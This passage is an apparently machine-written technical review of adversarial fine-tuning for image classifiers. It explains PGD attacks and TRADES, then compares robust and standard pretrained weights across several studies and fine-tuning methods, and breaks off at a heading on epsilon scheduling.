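# Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Models That Were Not Trained to Be Robust

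## What adversarial fine-tuning is and what it costs

Adversarial fine-tuning makes an existing neural network harder to fool. It takes a network that has already learned a task, usually recognising images, and continues training it on inputs altered so that the network gets them wrong. Most image models available for download were trained only on ordinary images, and they lose nearly all their accuracy when an attacker makes small, well-chosen changes to the input. Training a resistant network from random weights takes roughly ten times as much computation as ordinary training. Fine-tuning builds on existing training, so it should need fewer passes over the data.

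### Adversarial examples and the min-max objective

An adversarial example is an input that a model misclassifies even though it is very close to an ordinary one. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) report that a small network classified handwritten digits with 99.2% accuracy, which fell to 6.4% after a single computed change to each image.

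"Very close" needs a definition. The usual one looks only at the largest change to any single pixel value, which mathematicians write as the ℓ∞ norm of the perturbation δ:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \le \epsilon$$

The number ε is the perturbation budget. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 4/255 lets the attacker raise or lower every colour value in the image by up to four levels. This definition is convenient but rather narrow, since it excludes changes such as rotating the image or pasting a sticker on it. Mądry and colleagues point out that once ε exceeds half the full range, an attacker can turn any picture into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can be robust at that budget.

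Adversarial training builds the attacker into the training objective:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here θ stands for the network's weights, (x, y) for an image and its label drawn from the data 𝒟, and L for the loss, which grows as the prediction gets worse. The inner maximisation searches for the permitted change δ that raises the loss most, and the outer minimisation adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the changed image. If δ is fixed at zero, this is ordinary training. In practice, training alternates between searching for a δ that gives a high loss, with the weights held fixed, and updating the weights on x + δ as if it were a normal training image.

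It isn't obvious that this should work, since nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network. To test how much an approximate search misses, Mądry and colleagues started the search from 100,000 random points inside the budget for a handful of images. The final loss values clustered tightly, with no outliers. This is good evidence that gradient-based searches end up at about equally bad points, though there could still be an isolated, much worse point that gradients don't lead to.

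### One step of PGD, with numbers

The standard search is projected gradient descent (PGD). Each step computes

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

where α is the step size and Π, the projection, pulls any pixel that has left the budget back to its edge.

Suppose a three-pixel image of a cat has values x = (100, 200, 50), and a classifier computes the score s = 0.3x₁ − 0.2x₂ + 0.1x₃ + 7 and answers "cat" when s is positive. Here s = 2, so the answer is right. The attack has a budget of 4 levels per pixel and a step size of 3. With the logistic loss, log(1 + e^−s), the gradient with respect to the pixels is about (−0.036, 0.024, −0.012). PGD uses only the signs, (−1, +1, −1), and moves each pixel 3 levels in the matching direction, giving (97, 203, 47). No pixel is more than 4 levels from its original value, so the projection changes nothing.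 The score has dropped to 0.2, so the classifier still answers "cat", but only narrowly.

The signs stay the same in the next step, which gives (94, 206, 44). Every pixel is now 6 levels away from the original, so the projection clips the image to (96, 204, 46). The score is −0.4, so the model no longer classifies the image as a cat.

In this linear toy example, the score drops by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which is 4 × 0.6 = 2.4. A 224 by 224 pixel colour image has 150,528 values instead of three, so many tiny changes add up, which is much of why invisible changes can do such damage.

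A single step of size 4 would have reached the same end point here, because the gradient of a linear score never changes direction. In a real network it does change, so the attacker recomputes it at each step. The number of steps also matters in training. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks with one-step attacks at a large budget, the networks overfitted to those restricted perturbations and showed no robustness against PGD. For CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, they instead used seven steps of size 2/255 within a budget of 8/255. The resulting network classified 87.3% of clean images correctly, compared with 95.2% after ordinary training. Under a 20-step attack, it classified 45.8% correctly.

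### TRADES

Classic adversarial training, the objective above, shows the network only attacked images, each with its true label. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, started from a decomposition. The error under attack is the sum of two parts: the inputs that the model gets wrong anyway, and the inputs that it gets right but that lie within ε of its decision boundary. Their method, TRADES, gives each part its own term. In the form now common,

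$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{TRADES}} = \mathrm{CE}(f(x), y) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x')\big)$$

where f(x) is the predicted probability for each class, x′ the attacked image, CE the ordinary classification loss and KL the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are.

The loss therefore uses the label only for the clean image. For the attacked image, it penalizes any difference from the clean image's prediction, whether or not that prediction is correct. The attack also changes, searching for the x′ whose prediction differs most from f(x) instead of the one with the highest loss against the label. That difference and its gradient are both zero at the clean image, so the original algorithm adds a little random noise before the first step.

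The weight β controls the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, raising β from 0.1 to 5 increased robust accuracy under 20-step PGD from 26.5% to 50.6% but reduced clean accuracy from 91.3% to 81.7%. On a larger network, TRADES with β at 6 reached 84.9% clean and 56.6% robust accuracy, compared with 87.3% and 47.0% for classic adversarial training under the same attack.

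### Why each training step costs K + 1 times as much

Ordinary training on a batch of images takes one forward pass to get the loss and one backward pass to get the gradient for the weights. Each PGD step needs its own forward and backward pass to get the gradient for the pixels at the current image. An attack of K steps therefore takes K pairs of passes, and updating the weights on the finished adversarial images takes one more. At the common setting of K = 10, this K + 1 total is eleven times the work of ordinary training.

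Measured times match the K + 1 count only roughly. Zhang, Xing and colleagues say adversarial training is typically more than ten times slower than ordinary training. TRADES takes slightly more computation than the K + 1 count because its loss also requires a forward pass on the clean image. The computer must hold both passes in memory.

Fine-tuning does not change this factor of K + 1, but it needs fewer epochs (full passes over the training data) than training from scratch. At K = 10, ten adversarial epochs take about as much computation as 110 ordinary ones, and a hundred take as much as 1,100. Training only a few weights doesn't reduce the computation much, because each attack step still has to backpropagate through every layer to the pixels. Even training only the last layer requires all K attack steps in full.

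### Starting weights and ways of updating them

A standard pretrained model was pretrained only on clean data, while a robust one was pretrained on adversarial examples, which multiplied the compute for pretraining by K + 1, often on a much larger dataset than the one used for fine-tuning.

Full fine-tuning updates every weight of the pretrained model. Linear probing freezes all of them and trains only a new final layer, which maps the model's internal features to the classes of the new task.

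Several methods fall in between. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes a weight matrix and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it. For a 768 by 768 matrix and a rank of 8, this means training 12,288 numbers instead of 589,824. Adapters are small trainable layers inserted between the frozen ones. Each one usually compresses the signal to a few dimensions and expands it again, and its output is added to the original signal. Visual prompts leave the network unchanged and train either a pattern of pixels laid over or around every image, or a few extra vectors that a vision transformer (which reads an image as a sequence of patches) receives along with the patches.

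### CLIP

CLIP, a vision-language model that OpenAI released in 2021, was trained on pairs of images and captions from the web. An image encoder turns each image into a list of numbers called an embedding, and a text encoder turns each caption into an embedding of the same length. Each training step takes a batch of N pairs, computes the similarity between every image and every caption, and adjusts both encoders so that the N true pairs score high and the N² − N false ones score low. To classify a photograph, a user writes a caption for each candidate class ("a photo of a dog", "a photo of a heron"), embeds the captions and the photograph, and picks the class whose caption embedding is most similar to the photograph's. This method, called zero-shot classification, requires no labelled images of the candidate classes, and users can change the classes by changing the captions.

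An attacker can treat CLIP as an ordinary classifier. The caption embeddings act as a fixed final layer, the loss has a gradient with respect to the pixels, and PGD runs as before. But the defender has a new problem, because adversarial fine-tuning on one set of classes can damage CLIP's accuracy on all the others, which were the reason for using CLIP.

### How researchers measure robustness

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under a particular attack with a particular perturbation budget. It is an upper bound on the model's accuracy against the strongest possible attack within that budget, because a better attack may succeed on images where this one failed. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, for example, scored 50.0% against seven PGD steps and 45.8% against twenty.

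Croce and Hein (2020) assembled AutoAttack, in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, to make figures from different papers comparable. It combines four attacks. Two are versions of APGD, a variant of PGD that sets its own step size, and each uses a different loss. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary, and the fourth, Square Attack, makes random changes to square patches without using gradients. An image counts as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under all four. Croce and Hein fixed every setting in advance so that researchers can't weaken the test by tuning it badly. They also observed that for some classifiers one of the attacks fails dramatically while at least one other still works. By the time of *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack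 Ensembles* (2022), RobustBench, a public leaderboard, had used AutoAttack to rank more than 120 defences.

Measured robust accuracy depends heavily on the attack and the budget ε. *ImageNet Pre-training also Transfers Non-robustness* (Zhang, Sang and colleagues, 2021) reports results for a ResNet-18 trained on clean CIFAR-10 images, with no adversarial training. At a budget of 0.5, the model kept 57.3% accuracy against ten PGD steps but only 18.6% against AutoAttack. Against PGD at a budget of 2, it kept 1.1%. (The paper gives no unit, but 0.5 must mean half a level out of 255, since half of the full range would allow any image to be turned uniform grey.) A robust accuracy reported without its ε and attack is therefore close to meaningless, and a model with 45% at 2/255 may well be weaker than one with 40% at 8/255.

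### The first results, and what later work did to them

Jeddi, Shafiee and Wong (2020), in *A Simple Fine-tuning Is All You Need*, proposed taking a standard pretrained model and fine-tuning all its weights adversarially for only ten epochs. Their reason was overfitting. In long adversarial training, robust accuracy on test images peaks early and then falls while robust accuracy on the training images keeps climbing, so they let the learning rate start small, rise, and then decay fast before the model had time to overfit. They claimed a saving of eight to ten times in computation. The main results, with a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 2/255 on ImageNet:

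| Dataset | Training | Clean | PGD | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Classic adversarial, from scratch | 87.25% | 45.84% | 5,418 min |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial fine-tuning | 88.15% | 51.7% | 486 min |
| ImageNet | Classic adversarial, from scratch | 68.0% | 45.0% | about 280 h |
| ImageNet | One-step adversarial, from scratch | 61.0% | 43.5% | 12 h |
| ImageNet | Adversarial fine-tuning | 69.5% | 43.0% | 32 h |
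| ImageNet | Adversarial fine-tuning, weights pretrained on billion-scale extra data | 74.5% | 50.5% | 32 h |

The full time saving applies only to people who can download the starting weights. Jeddi and colleagues list about 750 minutes for standard training of the network they fine-tuned, so the 486 minutes can't include it. Adding it brings the CIFAR-10 total to about 1,240 minutes and reduces the speedup to a little over fourfold. The CIFAR-10 rows also compare two slightly different architectures. On ImageNet, one-step adversarial training was faster than fine-tuning, taking 12 hours, and matched its robust accuracy, though its clean accuracy was 8.5 points lower. Robustness was tested only with PGD, not AutoAttack.

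In *Adversarial Robustness*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020) came close to making an arbitrary pretrained network robust without adversarial training from scratch, some months before Jeddi and colleagues, who believed they were the first to do so. They pretrained networks on clean images with self-supervised tasks, such as predicting how far an image has been rotated, and then fine-tuned them adversarially on CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy at 8/255 reached 50.4% to 51.0% after 45 to 60 epochs, against 47.2% after 99 epochs from random weights. Ordinary fine-tuning gave 0.00% even when the pretraining had been adversarial, so robustness in the starting weights did not survive a full round of clean training.

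Zhang, Sang and colleagues studied the ordinary case of fine-tuning ImageNet weights on clean data. On CIFAR-10, the fine-tuned ResNet-18 matched the one trained from scratch on clean images (95.5% against 95.4%), but its accuracy under the weak PGD attack was only 1.3%, against 57.3% for the model trained from scratch. On a dataset of pet breeds, fine-tuning gave higher clean accuracy than training from scratch (89.8% against 60.6%) but lower robust accuracy (15.7% against 40.2%). To find the source of this weakness, they computed a single perturbation that fools the ImageNet model on most images and applied it to the other models. It also fooled the fine-tuned models but had little effect on those trained from scratch, which is fairly direct evidence that the fine-tuned models inherited the features the attack exploits.

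The size of the effect is less certain than the headline numbers imply. Under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, the model trained from scratch keeps 18.6% accuracy and the fine-tuned model 0.4%. On a flower dataset the order reverses, with 3.5% for the model trained from scratch and 11.4% for the fine-tuned model, although Zhang, Sang and colleagues write that fine-tuned models did worse by every criterion. The inherited weakness can also be reduced. When they fine-tuned the same ImageNet weights adversarially, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 1.3% to 74.5%, while clean accuracy fell by 15 points. Clean accuracy fell from 89.8% to 40.3% on the pet breeds, but by less than two points on the flowers.

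*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) is the broadest check on both papers so far. It fine-tuned 40 pretrained networks on six small datasets, using classic adversarial training and TRADES, and ranked the results over clean images, AutoAttack under three different norms, and accidental damage such as blur and noise. After 50 epochs of full fine-tuning, a model with standard weights ranked first, and the best model with robust weights ranked ninth. With five epochs, or with linear probing, models with robust weights took the first three places. Jeddi's ten epochs are closer to the short schedule, where a standard model is the weaker starting point. Enough adversarial training seems able to remove the vulnerability that Zhang, Sang and colleagues traced to ImageNet. However, part of the winner's lead may come from extra data, because it had learned from a far larger version of ImageNet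 with some 22,000 classes, while all five robust models had learned from the 1,000-class version.

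## Standard versus robust starting weights in two comparisons

In *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning*, Hua, Gu and colleagues (2023) write of the "necessity" of an adversarially robust pretrained model, but in *A Guide to Robust Generalization* the best network after 50 epochs had started from standard weights. The two studies update different parts of the network, use different attack budgets and measure results differently, which explains most of the apparent conflict.

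### Six tuning methods and three starting points

Hua and colleagues adapted two vision transformers of similar size, ViT-B and Swin-B, to both CIFAR-10 and Caltech256, a collection of photographs in 257 classes with only 57 training images per class. They compared full fine-tuning, adapters, LoRA, visual prompts (ten trainable vectors in every layer), linear probing, and a method that trains only the bias terms (the constants that each layer adds to its output). All six also train a new final layer.

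The starting weights came from public downloads. The standard ones had learned from the 1,000-class ImageNet. The robust ones had learned from the same images under a three-step PGD attack at 4/255. For ViT-B there was a third option, a version of CLIP trained on LAION-2B, a much larger collection of images and captions. Every run then trained on seven-step PGD examples at 8/255, and the researchers tested with ten steps at the same budget. For ViT-B, the results were as follows (clean accuracy / robust accuracy, in %):

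| Method | CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-10, CLIP | CIFAR-10, robust | Caltech256, standard | Caltech256, CLIP | Caltech256, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 87.9 / 50.5 | 78.5 / 45.3 | 89.3 / 51.6 | 52.8 / 25.9 | 37.2 / 5.3 | 71.0 / 36.7 |
| Adapter | 64.2 / 29.1 | 58.7 / 28.5 | 88.2 / 52.6 | 46.2 / 10.9 | 8.0 / 6.6 | 78.1 / 46.5 |
| LoRA | 82.4 / 47.7 | 69.4 / 41.0 | 90.0 / 56.3 | 1.0 / 1.1 | 4.9 / 4.9 | 75.2 / 45.2 |
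| Bias terms | 56.3 / 31.2 | 55.9 / 32.1 | 88.3 / 52.9 | 41.1 / 16.1 | 8.6 / 5.0 | 77.1 / 47.2 |
| Visual prompts | 68.6 / 31.4 | 40.4 / 24.9 | 88.6 / 54.3 | 36.9 / 9.9 | 7.7 / 4.9 | 75.5 / 46.8 |
| Linear probing | 53.0 / 0.2 | 74.9 / 0.0 | 84.4 / 35.8 | 53.8 / 0.5 | 26.1 / 0.5 | 79.4 / 48.2 |

Robust weights give higher robust accuracy than standard weights in every comparison in the table, and also for Swin-B, but the gap varies widely. On Caltech256, the best parameter-efficient result from standard weights on either network is 18.4% (visual prompts on Swin-B), while every such method reaches 45% to 55% from robust weights. Linear probing from standard weights never exceeds 2%. With full fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, however, the standard ViT-B is only 1.2 points behind the robust one, which is weak support for the word "necessity". The gap for Swin-B is larger, 51.8% against 59.1%.

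Full fine-tuning is the best method in all four combinations of network and dataset when it starts from standard weights, but it is often among the worst when it starts from robust weights. A natural explanation is that a standard network has to change its features to become robust, so updating every weight helps, while a robust network already has features worth keeping, which full fine-tuning can damage.

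Some of the low numbers come from runs that failed to train at all. From standard weights on Caltech256, LoRA has a clean accuracy of 1.0% on ViT-B and 0.3% on Swin-B, and training the bias terms of Swin-B gives 1.44% on both clean and attacked images. Guessing among 257 classes would give about 0.4%. When clean and robust accuracy are identical and tiny, the network is almost certainly giving the same answer to nearly every image. These runs don't show how robust LoRA could become from standard weights, but its 47.7% on CIFAR-10 suggests it could become fairly robust. Hua and colleagues searched over learning rates and weight decay, but the winning settings they list have no separate entry for standard weights, so it's unclear how much tuning the failed runs got. Facing a full-strength attack from the first step may also have hurt them, and researchers have since tried raising the attack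 strength gradually and redesigning the adapters.

The same doubt applies to CLIP. Hua and colleagues conclude that pretraining on a larger dataset can't replace robust pretraining, and on ViT-B the CLIP weights were no better than the standard ImageNet ones. But on Caltech256, four of the six CLIP runs have a clean accuracy below 9%, which is far too low for a model that can tell most everyday objects apart before any fine-tuning. The experiment is therefore good evidence that this recipe damages CLIP, but weaker evidence about how well CLIP's features could work with a different recipe.

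### Why a linear head cannot rescue frozen features

In the linear probing failures, by contrast, the network trained normally and reached reasonable clean accuracy, but its accuracy under attack was zero. *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks* (Nern, Georgi and colleagues, 2022) gives a short theorem that explains why.

Write g(x) for the list of features that the frozen network computes from an image x. The linear head has a row of weights W_j for each class j and gives that class the score f_j = W_j · g(x). Suppose the head answers "cat". It keeps that answer over "dog" as long as (W_cat − W_dog) · g(x) stays positive. An attack δ on the pixels moves the features by some amount Δ = g(x+δ) − g(x), which changes this quantity by (W_cat − W_dog) · Δ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the change can't be larger than the length of W_cat − W_dog times the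 length of Δ. So the answer y is safe from every attack within the budget if, for each of them,

$$\|g(x+\delta)-g(x)\|_2 \;<\; \min_{j\neq y}\frac{f_y - f_j}{\|W_y-W_j\|_2}$$

The right side is the distance in feature space from the image to the nearest decision boundary. The left side is how far the attacker can push the features, and it depends only on the frozen network.

Suppose a network with two features represents a cat photograph as g(x) = (3, 1), and W_cat − W_dog is (1, −1). The cat score leads by 2 and the weight difference has length √2, so the image's features are 2/√2 ≈ 1.41 from the boundary. If an attacker can move the features by at most 1, the prediction stays cat. If the network is fragile and the attacker can move them by (−4, 3), a distance of 5, they become (−1, 4), where the dog score leads by 5. Doubling all the head's weights makes it more confident but doesn't help,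 because the lead and the length of the weight difference both double and the distance remains 1.41.

The head can change the decision boundary but not the features it receives. If an attack moves a cat's features into the region where the dogs are, any boundary that classifies the attacked cat correctly will misclassify real dogs. Training the head on attacked images lets it rely on the features the attack moves least, but standard weights don't seem to provide enough of those. The theorem only holds in one direction, since an attack could move features a long way parallel to the boundary without doing harm. An attack that follows the gradient will rarely do this.

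Nern and colleagues also measured the left side by computing how far, on average, an attack moves the features of a network adversarially pretrained on ImageNet. The distance was 1.27 on ImageNet, 2.75 on Intel Image (photographs of scenery and streets), 15.7 on CIFAR-10 and 53.2 on Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothes). A linear head on these features had 85.3% robust accuracy on Intel Image, 16% on CIFAR-10 and 0% on Fashion-MNIST. The theorem's condition held for 56.2% of the Intel images, all of which the classifier got right under attack, and for 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 images.

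So a "robust" network is robust on images like those it was trained on. Nern and colleagues attribute the collapse on CIFAR-10 to the change in the data, which consists of tiny images enlarged to ImageNet size. This explanation fits the table above, where linear probing from robust weights is the best method on Caltech256, whose photographs resemble ImageNet's, and the worst on CIFAR-10.

### Robust linear initialization

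To separate inherited robustness from robustness learned during fine-tuning, Hua and colleagues also fine-tuned the robust weights on clean images only. On Caltech256, Swin-B kept 47.1% robust accuracy after linear probing and 0.16% after full fine-tuning, while the other methods kept between 0.8% and 11.5%. With adversarial training, linear probing reached 54.5% and full fine-tuning reached 49.1%. Linear probing thus gets most of its robustness from pretraining, while full fine-tuning loses that robustness and must relearn it from a small dataset.

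They checked when this advantage should appear. Across 51 models on five datasets, they computed the relative difference in performance between linear probing and full fine-tuning on clean data, and the relative difference in robust accuracy when both used adversarial training. The two differences had a correlation of 0.896. A practitioner could therefore run both methods on clean images, which takes little compute, and expect adversarial linear probing to do well where clean linear probing does. The evidence for this correlation is probably weaker than it looks, because the researchers paired every linear probing run with every full fine-tuning run on the same dataset, so a few runs produce many of the points.

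Their remedy, robust linear initialization, has two stages. The first is adversarial linear probing, with the pretrained network frozen. The second is adversarial fine-tuning by any of the other methods, starting from the probed head instead of a random one. For LoRA and adapters, the new modules start at zero, so the second stage begins with exactly the network that the first stage produced. The idea is that a random head's early errors cause large, meaningless changes to features that were fine.

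For full fine-tuning of Swin-B from robust weights, robust accuracy against ten-step PGD at 8/255 came out as follows:

| Dataset | Linear probing alone | Full fine-tuning, random head | Full fine-tuning, robust head |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 37.3 | 59.1 | 60.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 25.5 | 35.6 | 37.4 |
| Caltech256 | 54.5 | 49.1 | 55.4 |
| CUB-200 (birds) | 24.6 | 31.6 | 32.0 |
| Stanford Dogs | 45.5 | 24.8 | 45.6 |
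| Average | 37.5 | 40.0 | 46.3 |

Stanford Dogs accounts for most of the method's average gain of 6.2 points, contributing 20.8 of the 31 points gained across the five datasets. The second stage had almost no effect on that dataset. Clean accuracy is 91.55% before and after it, and the same is true of accuracy under AutoAttack, which stays at 73.5% at 4/255 and 30.9% at 8/255. On this dataset, linear probing beat full fine-tuning with a random head by a wide margin, and starting from the probed network avoided the damage that full fine-tuning caused. Stanford Dogs also consists of photographs from ImageNet, so the frozen features had an advantage that they would rarely have on a new task.

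Elsewhere the method improves full fine-tuning by half a point to six points. The parameter-efficient methods gain 0.5 to 2.2 points on average, though all of them get worse on the bird dataset. A version that needs less compute, because it takes its head from clean linear probing, reaches 52.9% on Caltech256 and keeps more than half of the full method's improvement there.

On the dog dataset, the ranking of the methods also depended on the attack budget. Under AutoAttack at 4/255, linear probing scored 73.5% and LoRA with a random head 63.3%. At 8/255 the order reversed, with 30.9% for linear probing and 32.4% for LoRA. Hua and colleagues suggest that this is because pretraining used attacks of 4/255, so a frozen network can't provide much robustness to larger ones.

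### Forty backbones at half the budget

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* covers far more networks but does not test adapters, LoRA or prompts. It combines 40 pretrained networks, two losses (classic adversarial training and TRADES) and three fine-tuning protocols. The resulting 240 combinations were each trained on six datasets, for 1,440 training runs. The protocols are full fine-tuning for 50 epochs, full fine-tuning for five epochs, and linear probing for 50 epochs. Training used ten-step APGD with a perturbation budget of 4/255, half that of Hua and colleagues. A 140-minute automatic search set the learning rates and weight decay for each combination, with separate values for the pretrained network and the new head.

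The five tests (clean images, accidental damage, and AutoAttack under three norms, with a budget of 4/255 for ℓ∞) give 30 accuracies over the six datasets. The sum score adds them up, so a perfect network would score 30. The Borda score gives each network points for its rank among the protocol's 80 networks on each of the 30 accuracies, which rewards consistency and ignores the size of the differences.

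After 50 epochs, ConvNeXt-B, a large convolutional network, ranked first under both scores, using ordinary supervised pretraining on the 22,000-class ImageNet and the TRADES loss. Its sum score was 19.79, a mean accuracy of 66%. The best five-epoch score was 7.73 (26%), and the best linear probing score was 9.13 (30%). The best 50-epoch score is more than two and a half times the best five-epoch score. The claim that it is "61% higher" reverses the comparison, since the five-epoch score is 61% lower.

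The mean of 66% covers five types of test, two of which involve no attack. A network that was perfect on clean and damaged images but failed under every attack would score 12 out of 30. The winner scored 19.79, so it averaged at least 43% on the 18 tests under AutoAttack, and probably more. It gained this robustness even though it had not been trained on adversarial examples before fine-tuning.

The ranking that puts the best robust network ninth mixes up robustness with the size of the pretraining dataset. Five of the architectures come in both a standard and a robust version pretrained on the 1,000-class ImageNet, which allows a fairer comparison. These are their sum scores after 50 epochs:

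| Architecture | TRADES, standard | TRADES, robust | Classic, standard | Classic, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 16.42 | 16.63 | 14.39 | 13.77 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 15.60 | 14.71 | 14.19 | 10.63 |
| ViT-B | 12.50 | 9.28 | 11.31 | 7.74 |
| DeiT-S | 6.86 | 13.21 | 8.40 | 11.17 |
| ResNet-50 | 8.87 | 9.83 | 7.89 | 11.79 |

Robust weights do better in five of the ten pairs. They help ResNet-50, an older convolutional network, and DeiT-S, a small transformer, with either loss. They hurt ConvNeXt-T and ViT-B with either loss and make little difference to ConvNeXt-B. Pretraining on the larger, 22,000-class ImageNet made a much bigger difference to ConvNeXt-B, raising its score from 16.42 to 19.79, which is equivalent to 11 points of mean accuracy. But a version that then had further clean training on the 1,000-class ImageNet scored only 17.02.

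ViT-B is the only network for which both studies compare standard and robust weights, and their results conflict. Hua and colleagues found robust weights better under full fine-tuning with the classic loss, by 1.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 10.8 on Caltech256. In the benchmark, the standard version is ahead by 3.6 in the sum score, or 12 points of accuracy on average. The tests differ in budget, datasets and scoring, so either result could be right in its own setting. But the benchmark's robust ViT-B also scored well below its robust DeiT-S, which has about a quarter as many parameters, even though bigger networks usually did better there. I suspect the robust ViT-B was poorly tuned, because the fixed 140 minutes allows fewer trials for a large network than for a small one, as the researchers acknowledge.

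CLIP pretraining also did better in the benchmark. ConvNeXt-B with CLIP pretraining on LAION-2B scored 19.40 with TRADES, second only to the winner. With ViT-B and the classic loss, the combination that Hua and colleagues used, CLIP weights scored 8.55, compared with 11.31 for standard ImageNet weights. Their negative result on CLIP therefore holds for that network and loss but doesn't extend to convolutional networks.

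### Short training and the limits of ranking

Robust networks took the first three places by Borda score after five epochs and after linear probing. Five epochs is very little training here, because the training sets range from 1,020 images (flowers) to 6,922 (cars) and the batch size was 1,042. The whole run consists of five weight updates on flowers and about 35 on cars. Five updates can't make a fragile network robust, so any robustness in the result must come from the starting weights.

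This changes how the short schedule compares with the one Jeddi and colleagues used. Measured in updates, their ten epochs are closer to the 50-epoch schedule than to the five-epoch one. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so even with batches of 1,042, ten epochs would take 480 updates, more than the 50-epoch protocol used on any of the six datasets. Their success with standard weights is unsurprising given the benchmark's 50-epoch results.

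The Borda ranking is less dependable in the two restricted protocols. Random guessing would give a sum score of about 0.55, given the number of classes in each dataset. After linear probing, EfficientNet-B0 (a small convolutional network) with TRADES scored 0.54 and still ranked tenth out of 80. An attack can't change the output of a network that ignores its input, so that network's 1% or 2% accuracy beats a working network whose accuracy the attack drives to zero. On the sum score, robust networks come first in both protocols, but standard ones take second place after five epochs and second to fourth after linear probing. These standard networks score about 7 to 8, which they could reach on clean and damaged images alone. The robust networks' lead on attacked images is probably real, since the eight robust entries for the three ConvNeXt and ResNet models and DeiT-S take the first eight Borda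 places after linear probing, with sum scores well above chance.

The researchers recommend linear probing as a low-compute way to predict which network will do best after 50 epochs of full fine-tuning. The two sets of scores correlate, especially with TRADES. But the top-ranked configuration in linear probing, the robust DeiT-S with the classic loss, came 37th in the full protocol.

### Testing the word "necessary"

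Two well-known methods assume robust starting weights. In *TWINS*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a ResNet-50 from standard and from robust weights on CIFAR-10 and Caltech-256, and found that the model started from standard weights was considerably less robust under AutoAttack at 8/255. The benchmark's ResNet-50 results agree, at half the perturbation budget. *TWINS* limits its stronger claim, that standard networks are substantially weaker, to "some challenging downstream tasks", and doesn't claim that a standard start always fails.

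Their method, TWINS, modifies batch normalization, a layer that rescales each feature using its mean and standard deviation. It trains two copies of the network that share all weights outside these layers. One copy normalizes with the statistics of the current batch, and the other keeps the statistics from robust pretraining. Half of each batch goes through each copy. Compared with classic adversarial fine-tuning, TWINS raised robust accuracy by an average of 1.21 points and clean accuracy by 2.18 points over five datasets. Liu and colleagues attribute part of the gain to inherited robustness. However, when they replaced the pretrained statistics with neutral values, the method still beat the baseline in clean or robust accuracy on some datasets. They attribute this to larger but no noisier gradients, which move the weights away from their starting point faster. Standard weights might also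 get this part of the benefit, though Liu and colleagues didn't test that.

They also tried two more direct ways to preserve the robustness of the pretrained weights: penalizing drift from the original features, and continuing to train on ImageNet images alongside the new ones. Neither improved robustness on CIFAR-10, and both reduced it on Caltech-256.

Xu, Zhang and Kankanhalli (2023) present *AutoLoRA* as a way to turn a pretrained feature extractor into a robust model for a new task, but the ResNets in their experiments had all been adversarially pretrained on ImageNet. They started from the finding that the clean and adversarial parts of a TRADES-style loss pull the shared weights in nearly unrelated directions, as shown by the low cosine similarity between the two gradients. AutoLoRA sends the clean images through an added LoRA branch, so that only the adversarial loss updates the main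 network. The branch's predictions on clean images then serve as soft targets for the main network on attacked images, and the branch is discarded after training. Despite its name, AutoLoRA is a form of full fine-tuning, because training still updates all the main network's weights.

Hua and colleagues report an average robust accuracy of 46.3% with Swin-B, compared with 36.4% for TWINS and 39.3% for AutoLoRA, both with ResNet-50. Part of this lead comes from the architecture, since Swin-B already reached 40.0% with plain full fine-tuning and a random head.

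Robust starting weights can fairly be called necessary for linear probing, since the theorem gives a reason and robust accuracy from standard weights is close to zero at 8/255. For adapters, prompts and bias tuning, robust weights are far better in the experiments of Hua and colleagues. Standard weights lowered robust accuracy by 20 points or more on CIFAR-10, where the runs did train. LoRA is less clear-cut, since it lost 8.6 points on CIFAR-10 and failed to train on Caltech256. Robust weights are not necessary for full fine-tuning. A standard ViT-B nearly matched the robust one on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and at 4/255 standard weights did better in half of the matched pairs.

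The perturbation budget remains a gap in the case for standard weights. Nobody ran the 40 networks at 8/255, where a standard start may need more data or more epochs than these small datasets allow. Hua and colleagues did use 8/255, but only with transformers, and they compared the starting weights only under PGD. The benchmark also didn't compare its winner with a network that had both robust pretraining and data from 22,000 classes.

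## Raising the attack strength gradually: epsilon scheduling

Some of Hua and colleagues' runs from standard weights may have failed because they used a full-strength attack while the new final layer was still random. *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues, 2025) studied this kind of failure and proposed starting on clean images, then raising the perturbation budget a little each epoch until it reaches the target.

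The experiments used six standard pretrained networks. ViT-B and ResNet-50 were trained on the 1,000-class ImageNet, and Swin-B and ConvNeXt-B on the 22,000-class version and then the 1,000-class one. The other two were the ViT-B and ConvNeXt-B image encoders of CLIP models trained on LAION-2B. Of the five datasets, Caltech256 contains everyday objects, and the others require distinguishing 200 bird species (CUB-200), 120 dog breeds, 196 car models and 100 aircraft variants. Every run fine-tuned the full network for 50 epochs with classic adversarial training. Seven-step APGD generated the training examples, and ten-step APGD tested the fine-tuned models.

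### Failure at a fixed budget

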